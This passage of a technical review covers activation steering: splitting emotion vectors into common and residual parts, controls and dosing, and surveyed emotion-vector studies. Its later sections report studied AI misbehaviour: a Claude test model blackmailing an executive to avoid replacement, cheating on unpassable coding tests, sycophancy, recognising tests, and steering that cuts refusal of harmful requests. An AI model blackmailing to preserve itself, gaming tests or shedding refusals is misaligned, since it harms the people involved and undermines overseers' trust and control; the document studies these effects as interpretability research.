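2. If the vectors have been residualised on one another, report the original cosines. Use the inverse matrix to check the calculation, and don't present the new cosines as a finding.
3. Compute each vector from two separate halves of its data. Collect more examples if the halves disagree.
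4. Match the positive and negative examples for each concept on the other concepts in the family.
5. Use many more neutral texts than texts per concept, or give each concept its own neutral sample.
6. Compute c on one set of topics or speakers and test it on another, with separate neutral texts for each.
7. Shuffle "concept" and "neutral" labels to test c, and shuffle the concept labels among themselves to test the residuals.
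8. Before testing whether c is orthogonal to the residuals, estimate them from different texts.
9. Steer with c and with the residuals, using several random seeds and scoring every behaviour in the family.

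## Steering with each part on its own

Checking the arithmetic of a split doesn't show what either part does to the text a model writes. The simplest account is that the common part, c, steers the text toward a family of concepts and the residual determines which one. For emotions, c would make the text emotional, and the residual for anger would make the emotion anger. To test this, an experimenter has to add the parts separately and score the other emotions as well as the target.

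### What to add

With anger as the target, the experimenter steers the same prompts at the same layer with each of the following:

1. Nothing
2. The full vector, c + r_angry
3. The common part c alone
4. The residual r_angry alone
5. The common part with another member's residual, such as c + r_sad
6. Several random directions

Comparing c + r_angry with c + r_sad is the most direct test of whether the residuals determine which emotion the model expresses, because c stays fixed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a similar standard for single concepts. A causal claim about a "Paris" vector requires that adding it makes Paris words more likely relative to Tokyo words, that adding the "Tokyo" vector does the reverse, and that adding random directions does neither.

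Some of the prompts should already call for an emotional reply, since a residual that only affects which emotion is expressed may have no effect on a neutral prompt. Each vector should also be tested at several strengths, including negative ones. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* takes half the difference between the scores under positive and negative steering, which cancels any effect common to both, such as less coherent text.

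Steering in random directions shows what adding any vector of the same length as the steering vector would do. In Kuli's speech model, four random directions left the classifier's score for neutral speech between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.60 without steering. Emotion vectors of the same length lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.13.

Random directions are a weak control, though. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) moved steered activations sideways, keeping their length and their alignment with the concept fixed. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Random sideways directions did the least damage, and directions along which activations naturally vary did the most. A steering vector comes from real activations, so it may disrupt the model more than a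 random vector would, whatever it represents. A vector computed from the same texts with shuffled labels is a stricter control. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) uses both random and shuffled-label vectors at matched length.

### What to score

Every output needs a score for each member of the family, one for whether it belongs to the family, and one for fluency. The member scores should be independent of one another. Many emotion classifiers return probabilities that add up to 1, so they can't show all the emotions rising at once, which steering with c might cause. The fluency score is needed because a vector that turns the text into nonsense will also appear to remove side effects.

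If the simple account is right, the results should look like this:

| Vector added | Emotional at all | Anger | Other emotions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | Rises | Rises most | Little change | Small loss |
| c alone | Rises | Rises a little | Rise a little | Small loss |
| r_angry alone, neutral prompts | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| r_angry alone, emotional prompts | Little change | Rises | Fall | Little change |
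| c + r_sad | Rises | Little change | Sadness rises most | Small loss |
| Random or shuffled-label vectors | Little change | Little change | Little change | Varies |

Any of three results would refute this hypothesis. If r_angry alone makes neutral text as angry as the full vector does, the model doesn't need c to produce emotional text. If c + r_angry and c + r_sad produce the same mixture of emotions, the residuals don't determine which emotion the text expresses. And if steering with c has no more effect than steering with the shuffled-label vectors, c isn't a useful direction for the emotion family, even if it accounts for most of each vector's length.

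Each part may also do some of both jobs. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) ran a similar test on a speech model's internal components instead of its steering vectors. Thirteen components were in all three sets selected for anger, happiness and sadness. These shared components alone recovered 79 to 86 per cent of the full set's effect, and the emotion-specific ones alone recovered 58 to 59 per cent. Together these figures exceed 100 per cent, so they can't be read as each group's share of the effect. The same caution applies to the 50 per cent that Ha and colleagues' residual for interpretations retained.

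The shared components also helped determine the emotion. When the experimenters replaced these components' activations with those from a different emotion, the target score fell in 47 of 48 cases. A component that every emotion uses can take a different value for each, whereas c is by definition the same for all of them.

### Matched norm and natural dose

When steering with one part alone, the experimenter can add it at its natural dose, which is the length it has inside the full vector, or at matched norm, which means rescaling it to the length of the full vector.

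Take v₂ = (3, −1, 1) from the earlier example, with common part (3, 0, 0) and residual (0, −1, 1).

| Vector | Length | Share of full length | Factor needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 3.32 | 100% | 1 |
| Common part | 3.00 | 90% | 1.11 |
| Residual | 1.41 | 43% | 2.35 |

Rescaling each part to the full vector's norm barely changes the common part but more than doubles the length of the residual, along with any error in it. For example, if sampling error contributes a component of length 0.5 to the residual, that component is 15 per cent of the full vector's length but 35 per cent of the residual's, and rescaling stretches it to 1.17.

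Real residuals can be noisier than this. Kuli built emotion vectors from separate halves of the speakers and compared them. The two "angry" vectors had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60. If cosines between separate halves measure repeatable content, about 60 per cent of the squared length of "angry" is common to both emotions and 5 per cent is specific to anger. The other 35 per cent comes from the particular speakers and from noise. After removing what anger shares with surprise, only an eighth of the residual's squared length would be repeatable. Using all ten speakers should raise that to about 22 per cent, but scaling the residual to a matched norm would still mostly amplify noise.

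Steering with a part at its natural dose shows what it contributes when someone uses the full vector, while steering at matched norm shows how effective its direction is per unit of length. If a residual does nothing at natural dose but works at matched norm, its direction is useful but the full vector contains too little of it to have an effect. If it fails at both, it may be inert or badly estimated, and a split-half test can help tell which.

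*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) rescales all behaviour vectors in a layer to their average length, so a given α adds the same amount for each behaviour. For comparisons across layers or models, it also reports the added length relative to the typical length of the residual stream.

### A grid of two strengths

Instead of choosing one dose, an experimenter can give each part its own strength:

h → h + a·c + b·r_i

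The conditions discussed so far are then points on one grid. For v₂ they are:

| Condition | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 1 | 1 |
| Common part, natural dose | 1 | 0 |
| Common part, matched norm | 1.11 | 0 |
| Residual, natural dose | 0 | 1 |
| Residual, matched norm | 0 | 2.35 |
| Half the common part removed, then rescaled | 0.80 | 1.61 |

The last row shows how matching the norm can mislead. Halving the common part gives (1.5, −1, 1), and restoring the original length multiplies every component by 1.61. The model then receives only 20 per cent less of the common part but 61 per cent more of the residual, so an improvement could come from either change. Kuli's partial-removal experiment rescaled its vectors in this way, and the vectors for three of its four emotions were about as closely aligned with the shared direction as v₂ is with c.

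The grid also shows whether the parts depend on each other. Let S(a, b) be the average anger score at strengths a and b. The interaction is

S(a, b) − S(a, 0) − S(0, b) + S(0, 0)

Suppose 5 per cent of replies are angry without steering, 15 per cent with c alone, 10 per cent with r_angry alone and 60 per cent with both. The interaction is 60 − 15 − 10 + 5, or 40 percentage points. A large positive value on neutral prompts fits the simple account, in which the residual works only once c has made the text emotional. A value near zero means the parts contribute separately. The limits at 0 and 100 per cent can create or hide an interaction when scores are close to them, so the moderate strengths are the most informative.

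Five values of a and five of b give 25 combinations, which means 5,000 replies per emotion with 200 prompts. A smaller version would run all 25 combinations for two or three emotions and only the main conditions for the rest.

### Why length matters in itself

Adding a vector turns the activation towards a new direction and usually changes its length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the experimenter adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The result has length 11.2 and a cosine of 0.45 with the added vector. If the experimenter instead adds a residual with 43 per cent of the full vector's length, also at right angles, the result has length 10.2 and a cosine of 0.21 with the residual. At its natural dose, the residual therefore turns the activation less and changes its length less than the full vector does.

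Aparin and Gaintseva separated these effects in seven models, using directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from whole activations, from activations rescaled to length 1, and from the length alone. For one sentiment dataset in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 92.5 per cent with whole activations, 92.4 per cent with rescaled ones and 53.4 per cent with length alone. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, so nearly all the information that a linear classifier could use was in the activations' direction.

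The length of the activations still affected output quality. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept and kept their original length, perplexity rose sharply. Making the turned activations 20 per cent longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target task changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The suggested explanation is that a strong concept component leaves too little room for everything else the activation must represent unless the whole activation grows, though the experiments did not test this directly. They steered each model at only one depth, three quarters of the way through.

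Matched norm does not guarantee a matched angle, because an activation may already point partly along the added direction. Let R be the activation's length, t its starting cosine with that direction and γ the cosine wanted. The length to add is

R × (γ√(1 − t²)/√(1 − γ²) − t)

With R = 10 and a target cosine of 0.45, an activation that starts at right angles to the added vector needs an addition of 5, but one that starts with a cosine of 0.2 needs only 2.9. Emotional prompts may already contain some of c. If so, adding the same amount of c to emotional and neutral prompts would leave the emotional prompts' activations more closely aligned with c. Reporting the cosine and length of the steered activations in each condition would show whether two parts were added in comparable doses.

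### Side effects without overlap

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing a shared component reduced a side effect of steering. Steering towards sycophancy raised the average success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers by 10.6 points. The experimenters learned a safety-weakening component for each of several behaviours, and these components pointed in similar directions. Removing their mean cut the rise to 4.7 points and preserved the sycophancy.

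Side effects can also have causes other than overlap. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created links between unrelated behaviours and then tested whether steering one would bring out the other. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on invented documents about a character with two traits. One character loved owls and acacia trees, another studied quantum computing in order to conquer humanity, and a third explained science like a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. The training barely changed the model's ordinary answers.

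The researchers then steered the trained model with a vector for the first trait of each pair. To rule out overlap, they computed a vector for the second trait and projected it out of the steering vector at every layer. The table shows the highest rate at which the second trait appeared.

| Trait steered → other trait scored | Original vector | After projection | Original vector, model without the documents |
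|---|---|---|---|
| Owls → acacia trees | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Quantum computing → conquering humanity | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Rubber-duck style → discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% | 0% |

Projection made no clear difference. Each rate comes from ten answers, so every change in the table is a difference of one answer. The first trait still reached 100 per cent after projection, which shows that the altered vectors still worked.

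The figures are maxima over all 32 layers and many strengths, and the most effective settings shifted after projection, so the side effect could have weakened at a given setting without lowering the maximum. The researchers also trained the couplings in deliberately, so the rates don't show how common such links are in ordinary models. But the experiment shows that a side effect can survive when the two steering vectors are exactly at right angles. A likely reason is that later layers connect the traits, so a model writing as a lover of owls also mentions the acacia trees it learned to associate with that character. Removing a direction before those layers doesn't remove the association.

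Sympathy dropped when Ha and colleagues steered towards questions, even though the two vectors were nearly orthogonal. So an experimenter has to score the other members of the family even when the residual has no overlap with them.

### Why prompts respond differently

A part can also help on some prompts and hinder on others, which an average can hide. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a geometric reason for this. They define an axis for each prompt as the difference between its activations with and without an instruction to express the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many examples rarely lines up with this axis, so it has one component along the axis and another perpendicular to it.

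According to the hypothesis, the axis component moves the model towards the concept, and the sideways component can speed this up or hold it back, depending on which way it points around the axis. This is why the hypothesis uses a cylinder. Some directions around the axis contain more of the target concept, and others contain more of the competing concepts. These directions differ between prompts and cannot be determined from the axis. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and different mixtures of concepts can then add up to the same difference vector.

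Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Gemma, when they shrank the sideways component, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the output also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but they did not restore the vector to its original length, and steering less strongly with any vector would tend to have the same two effects.

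They also tested whether prompts with similar axes need similar strengths before the concept appears, as they should if the axis determined how a prompt responds. The correlation between the similarity of the axes and the difference in required strength was −0.034, effectively zero. The hypothesis predicts this, but noisy measurements of the required strength could also produce it. The evidence that responses vary between prompts is stronger than the evidence that a cylinder explains the variation.

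When a steering vector is split into c and r_angry, "sideways" is relative to each prompt's axis, not to c. Both parts can have sideways components, so either may affect different prompts differently. A results table should therefore include, for each part, the percentage of prompts on which it raised the target score and the percentage on which it lowered it.

### What behaviour alone can't establish

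Even if the results match the simple account on every prompt, they don't prove that c is the model's representation of emotionality, because c may include directions that don't affect the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument formally. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's scores for the next token is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of the scores' sensitivities to each dimension of the activation. If some vector z satisfies Jz = 0, then

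J(v + z) = Jv + Jz = Jv

To this approximation, adding any multiple of z to v does not change its effect, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour. Collecting more output will not determine which of them is "the" vector for a concept.

The theorem assumes that the model's functions are smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also needs at least one direction z with no effect, which those assumptions don't guarantee. Because J changes from prompt to prompt, z must have no effect for every prompt for the vectors to be equivalent in general. The result covers only the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger.

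Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added random directions at right angles to each vector and scored the output with trait classifiers. The additions changed the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible effect. They also compared the usual mean-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosines between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their trait scores differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

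These results support the theorem less strongly than they seem to. The tables of trait scores compare the steered outputs only with each other, not with unsteered text, so two vectors that both did very little would also look equivalent. In a separate test, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, even on prompts similar to those used to build the vectors.

The token scores show that the added directions did affect the output, whereas a direction with Jz = 0 would have left the scores unchanged. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random direction of equal length moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. The random directions evidently changed what the model was likely to write without consistently strengthening or weakening the trait.

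Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that most of the activation space has no effect on the output, but they measured how activations vary over 200 prompts, not how the output responds to them. If each prompt supplies one activation, the activations can vary in at most 199 directions. At least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would then appear unused, regardless of whether they affect the output.

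The algebra is still correct wherever such directions exist, and it applies directly to a split. For any inert z,

v_i = (c + z) + (r_i − z)

Steering with c + z has the same effect as steering with c, and steering with r_i − z has the same effect as steering with r_i. But the vectors' lengths change, which changes the common part's share of the vector and the factor needed to match norms. If a residual is mostly inert, steering with it at matched norm still applies too small an effective dose. The two-strength grid avoids part of this problem because it compares effects over a range of strengths and doesn't assume that equal lengths are equal doses.

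A steering test can support the claim that adding c makes text emotional and that adding r_angry makes emotional text angry. An experimenter can also specify c exactly, because the data and baseline determine the family mean. Claiming that the model itself uses c to represent emotionality would require evidence from inside the model, such as evidence that c appears in its activations when it processes new emotional text and that c affects later layers.

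## Emotion and sentiment vectors

Early work on emotion in language models looked for a single direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found one that separates positive from negative text across several tasks, and showed that changing activations along it changes what a model writes. Context such as negation also changed the sentiment the models represented.

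A sentiment direction is a shared axis, with sadness, anger and fear at the same end. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether one direction is enough even for sentiment alone. It uses positive and negative descriptions of the same event, with variations in how the language is used. The differences between the two descriptions form their own family of vectors. The direction they share is the common part, and any systematic effect of usage is in the residuals.

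### The main axes in Claude's emotion vectors

When Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to their 171 emotion vectors, the first component explained 26 per cent of the variance and the second explained 15 per cent. For 45 of the emotions, they compared the components with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated). The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. At some layers, arousal was spread across the second and third components.

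Sofroniew and colleagues had already removed the common part when they built the vectors, so valence here is an axis shared among the residuals. The percentages therefore don't show how much of an emotion vector is simply "emotional". The two axes account for 41 per cent of the variance among the residuals, and the other 59 per cent includes finer distinctions. Sorting the vectors into ten clusters grouped joy with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility.

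Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this geometry surprising, and expect a simple word-embedding model to show something similar. Steering is a better test of whether the axes affect the model's behaviour.

### Steering choices along the pleasant–unpleasant axis

In one steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector, scaled to half the typical activation norm, at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

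They repeated this with 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion's activation had tracked Claude's preferences without steering, the more steering with its vector shifted those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85. A single valence axis could produce most of this pattern, because pleasant emotions would raise the ratings and unpleasant ones would lower them. The 35 results are therefore not independent evidence that each emotion has its own effect.

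Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of emotions and stories. Emotion activations again correlated with preferences, with an absolute correlation above 0.3 for 139 of the 171 emotions. But steering had the opposite effect, with a correlation of −0.962 instead of the original 0.85. Hong suggests that positive steering made Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly, which lowered the average.

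The reversal is small despite the strong correlation. Adding "content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, less than 1 per cent of the 689 points between Llama's most and least preferred categories. Hong steered with the 35 emotions whose activations correlated most strongly with preference, whereas the original study chose emotions across the range. Hong's selection favours two groups at opposite extremes, and even a small difference between such groups can give a correlation near 1 or −1.

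A different experiment found the expected effect in the same Llama model. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built one vector by subtracting the average of four unpleasant states from the average of four pleasant ones. They had models write six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and then choose which place to continue in.

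In the strictest version, the models wrote everything without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through each model again, added the valence vector only while it processed the passages about one zone, and switched steering off before the model chose a zone. The text was the same in every condition, and only the model's stored intermediate results for it (the KV cache) differed. Positive steering still made the model more likely to choose that zone, negative steering made it less likely, and stronger steering had larger effects. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B but not Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

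The contrast with Hong's result could come from the task. The activities Hong used included unsafe ones that Llama had learned to reject, whereas the zones had no prior meaning. Hong also steered at a later layer.

Berg and Kaiser's result shows that a shared axis can influence choices without the residual of any single emotion. The effect was about the same size when the passages described someone else's visit, so the models seem to have represented the zone as pleasant or unpleasant for anyone. In OLMo-2-32B, which has intermediate training versions available, the effect was small after supervised fine-tuning and emerged mainly during training on preferences between pairs of answers. When Berg and Kaiser gave this model tools to control its own steering, it often removed negative steering but did not tend to add positive steering.

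The vector may also encode some arousal, because the pleasant states were mostly calm (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and the unpleasant ones were mostly agitated (distress, frustration, weariness and dread).

### Different effects from emotions of similar valence

Other behaviours depend on more than valence. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. The steering vectors in the table had 5 per cent of the typical activation norm.

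| Vector | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Valence could explain these four figures, but not the results for other emotions. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Adding the "angry" vector increased it at low strength but reduced it at high strength, apparently because the enraged assistant exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

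Arousal doesn't explain the remaining difference either. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and agitated, yet subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, while subtracting the "desperate" vector eliminated it. With "nervous" subtracted, the model sounded confident and expressed few moral doubts. This is the study's clearest evidence that the part of an emotion vector beyond valence and arousal can change behaviour.

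Results were similar on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Raising the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 per cent, while raising "calm" over the same range lowered it from about 65 to 10 per cent. In one task, adding "desperate" led the model to cheat without any visible sign of emotion, while subtracting "calm" led it to cheat with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Scoring only the emotional tone of the output would have missed the effect of "desperate" in this task.

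Sycophancy followed valence more closely. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, but their effects on sycophancy depended on the steering strength.

A more direct test would remove the first two components from the "desperate" vector, rescale the remainder and steer with it. If blackmail still rose, neither component would be necessary for the effect.

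### Fear, danger and vision-language models

If a fear vector makes a model more cautious, the cause might be fear itself, unpleasantness, or emotion in general. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied this in a model that rates the safety of buildings from photographs taken after an earthquake. Zhou found the fear direction using emotional photographs that showed no structural damage, then added it during the building task.

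The test set had 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others. Without steering, the model identified 27.0 per cent of the unsafe buildings and rated none of the others unsafe. Adding the fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings it identified to 75.7 per cent, and subtracting the vector eliminated "unsafe" ratings. Steering with either a random direction or a happiness direction of the same length had no significant effect.

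The fear vector made the model call buildings unsafe on less evidence, but did not make it better at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones. Zhou's measure of discrimination fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The published statistics imply that the steered model wrongly flagged 10 of the 28 safe buildings.

The happiness control makes a general effect of emotion unlikely. It also counts somewhat against an effect of valence alone. If only valence mattered, adding happiness should have reduced "unsafe" ratings, as subtracting fear did, but ten correct ratings left little room to detect a reduction. To separate fear from other unpleasant emotions, an experimenter would need to compare it with sadness, which is unpleasant but not threatening.

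Anger has a similar effect to fear in a related task. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, steered models that were shown photographs of faces. The vectors for anger and fear both shifted judgements from "safe" towards "dangerous", and the happiness vector shifted them towards "safe". The effect that anger and fear share could still be specific to threat, since an angry person may be dangerous.

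Xing and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether emotion vectors from text and images are interchangeable. They built vectors for six emotions from stories, real faces, and artificial faces and scenes, subtracting the average of the six each time. Within a model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they had similar effects when added at the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, an image-derived vector raised the log-probability of its own emotion by 4.96 and lowered the others by 1.43 on average. Vectors from stories produced a similar pattern. Much of each vector must therefore reflect its source without affecting this task, so a low cosine is poor evidence that two vectors have different effects.

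Emotion vectors from different models had cosines near zero, as we would expect when each model has its own coordinates. A mapping between two models, fitted to their activations on ordinary ImageNet photographs, raised the average cosine for matching emotions to 0.47. The mapped vectors also steered the second model.

Relationships among the emotions depended more on the source of the examples than on the choice of model. Xing and colleagues compared the full pattern of similarities among the six emotions and found a median agreement of 0.95 across models with the same source, but 0.66 across sources within the same model. In one collection of real faces, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger than in the others. The residual for disgust may therefore be quite different from one collection to another.

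### Valence and arousal as separate controls

Since two axes explain much of the variation among emotion vectors, one can also steer with the axes directly. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They found the axes as follows:

1. For each of 27 emotions, average the last-token activations on Reddit comments with that label, and subtract the average on neutral comments.
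2. Subtract the mean of the 27 vectors. This removes the common part.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the residuals and record each emotion's coordinates on the leading components.
4. Ask the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1.
5. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the ratings from the coordinates.
6. Convert the regression coefficients into two directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other.

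With Z for the coordinates and y for the centred ratings, step 5 finds the coefficients β (not the fraction β used for partial removal) that minimise

|Zβ − y|² + λ|β|²

The second term keeps the coefficients small, which limits overfitting when there are many components and only 27 emotions.

In Llama, the first component alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. With several components, the regression reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These correlations were measured on the same 27 ratings that determined the axes, so the axes would work less well on new material. When Sun and colleagues projected the activations for 44,728 English words onto the axes, the correlations with human ratings were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal figure partly to the lack of context, since it is hard to judge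 intensity from a single word.

Steering changed the tone of the text in the expected directions, though not symmetrically. On a five-point scale, steering valence in either direction changed the valence of the output by about 0.75. Steering towards higher arousal raised arousal by 0.50, but steering towards lower arousal reduced it by only 0.16, and neither had much effect on valence. Steering towards pleasantness also raised arousal by 0.49, nearly as much as steering towards higher arousal did, and steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22.

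The arousal axis also affected refusal. The next table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama refused in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Steering strength along arousal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% |

Steering along the arousal axis at a strength of +0.45 cut refusal to about 5 per cent, but it also made 29 to 71 per cent of outputs abnormal, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary refusals. In Qwen3-14B, steering at +3.0 reduced refusal from 89.5 to 67.0 per cent with almost no abnormal output. Nine random directions left Llama's refusal rates within 2 to 3 percentage points of normal.

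Steering towards higher arousal also made Llama agree with users more often. On a set of political questions, it matched the user's opinion in 78 per cent of cases without steering, 84 per cent with arousal at +0.30 and 61 per cent at −0.30. Valence had a larger but less consistent effect. Steering towards unpleasantness cut agreement on the political questions to 47 per cent, but on another set, steering valence in either direction reduced agreement.

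Sun and colleagues explain these effects by the words that begin answers. In Llama, 77.1 per cent of refusals contained "I can't" and no compliant answer did, while compliant answers often began with "Here" or "Yes". The output vectors for refusal words point slightly towards the unpleasant, low-arousal ends of the two axes, so raising arousal makes those words less likely. At +0.30, a refusal word was the most likely first token for 68 per cent of harmful requests, down from 91 per cent.

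To test this explanation, they froze the scores of 21 such words at their values for the first token. Refusal fell from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. The words matter for refusal, but the test doesn't show that steering works through them. With the scores frozen, lowering arousal still raised refusal from 26.0 to 44.0 per cent, an increase of 18 points, compared with 3.5 points without freezing. Steering may have acted through other words, or the frozen scores may already have included its effect on the first token.

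### A possible common part in the refusal results

Sun and colleagues removed the common part in step 2, but they also steered with six emotion vectors built using neutral comments as the baseline. These vectors should still contain the common part. The unsteered model refused 86.5 per cent of the requests.

| Vector added | Refused at strength 0.10 | Refused at strength 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.5% | 97.5% |
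| Disgust | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Excitement | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| Fear | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Joy | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Sadness | 93.0% | 98.5% |

All six emotion vectors increased refusal. Joy and excitement are very pleasant and highly arousing in Llama's ratings, and raising arousal reduces refusal, so the valence and arousal axes predict that those two vectors would reduce it. Sun and colleagues point out that each emotion mixes valence and arousal, which can explain why the effects differ in size but not why all six have the same sign.

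One possible explanation is that the common part of the emotion vectors raises refusal and outweighs the effect of arousal. Another is that directions derived from real text disrupt the model more than random ones, which leads to refusals. Steering with the mean of the 27 vectors, then with each residual, and comparing the results to a shuffled-label control could distinguish between the two.

### Curved emotion geometry

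Steering towards either end of the valence axis increases arousal, which suggests that the two axes are not fully independent. Very pleasant and very unpleasant texts both tend to be intense, so emotions would form a V on a plot of arousal against valence, with neutral text at the bottom.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found such a shape in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart using the model's activations, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. A flat map based on these distances matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma and 17 of 32 in Mistral. They then used Isomap, which measures distance through chains of near neighbours and so follows a curve instead of cutting across it. This appeared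 to bring the V closer to a straight line.

A linear split would miss how pleasantness and emotionality are related in the toy model. Neutral text is at (0, 0), "happy" at (12, 5) and "angry" at (12, −5). Adding two milder emotions halfway from neutral, "content" at (6, 2.5) and "annoyed" at (6, −2.5), moves the common part to (9, 0), so the residual for "content" is (−3, 2.5). Steering with this residual would make text more pleasant but less emotional. Projecting out the common direction would instead give (0, 2.5), half the corresponding vector for "happy". This would avoid the drop in emotionality, but would also discard the increase in emotionality that accompanies greater pleasantness from neutral to "happy".

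Interpolation has a similar problem. If we keep the common part of "happy" and "angry" fixed and move gradually from the "happy" residual to the "angry" one, we pass through (12, 0), where text would be intensely emotional but neither pleasant nor unpleasant. There may be few real texts like that. The path along the V goes from "happy" through "content", neutral and "annoyed" to "angry".

Choi and Weber call the curvature modest and find that linear methods approximate it well. Their distances between the 20 emotions in Gemma spread over about 17 dimensions. This could partly be because they use classifier accuracy as the distance. If a classifier can separate nearly every pair almost perfectly, all the distances are nearly equal, and 20 equally distant points need 19 dimensions.

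Sun and colleagues describe the emotions they studied as forming a circle rather than a V. The difference could arise because Choi and Weber include neutral text as a point on their map, while Sun and colleagues use it only as a baseline.

### Partial removal in a speech model

In Claude and in Sun's main experiments, the common part was absent from the start. Kuli directly varied the amount of the common part in the speech model Moshi, using neutral recordings as the baseline. With each of the four vectors rescaled to length 1, the first singular vector accounted for 61 to 64 per cent of their total squared singular values at the three layers where Kuli steered.

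That share alone is weak evidence of a common part, since noise could produce about the same figure when the vectors share a neutral average. The overlap between "angry" and "surprise" across separate groups of speakers is stronger evidence, because errors in a single neutral average can't explain it.

Kuli then used the formula for partial removal to keep all, half, a quarter or none of the shared component, and rescaled the vectors before steering. Each score is the average probability that an emotion classifier gave to the intended emotion.

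| Emotion | All kept | Half kept | Quarter kept | None kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.119 | 0.016 |
| Happy | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.534 | 0.205 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Sad | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.701 |

The "sad" vector barely changed because it contained little of the shared component. This makes it a useful control, since it shows that the procedure doesn't substantially change every vector.

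Halving the component helped separate "angry" from "happy". In speech steered towards anger, the happiness score fell from 0.334 to 0.162, below the anger score for the first time. A speech recogniser's word error rate on the output also fell, from 32.2 to 22.6 per cent. The new anger score of 0.288 is close to the 0.315 that Moshi reached when Kuli fed real angry recordings through its output, so the model may be unable to sound much angrier, although the recordings and sentences were different.

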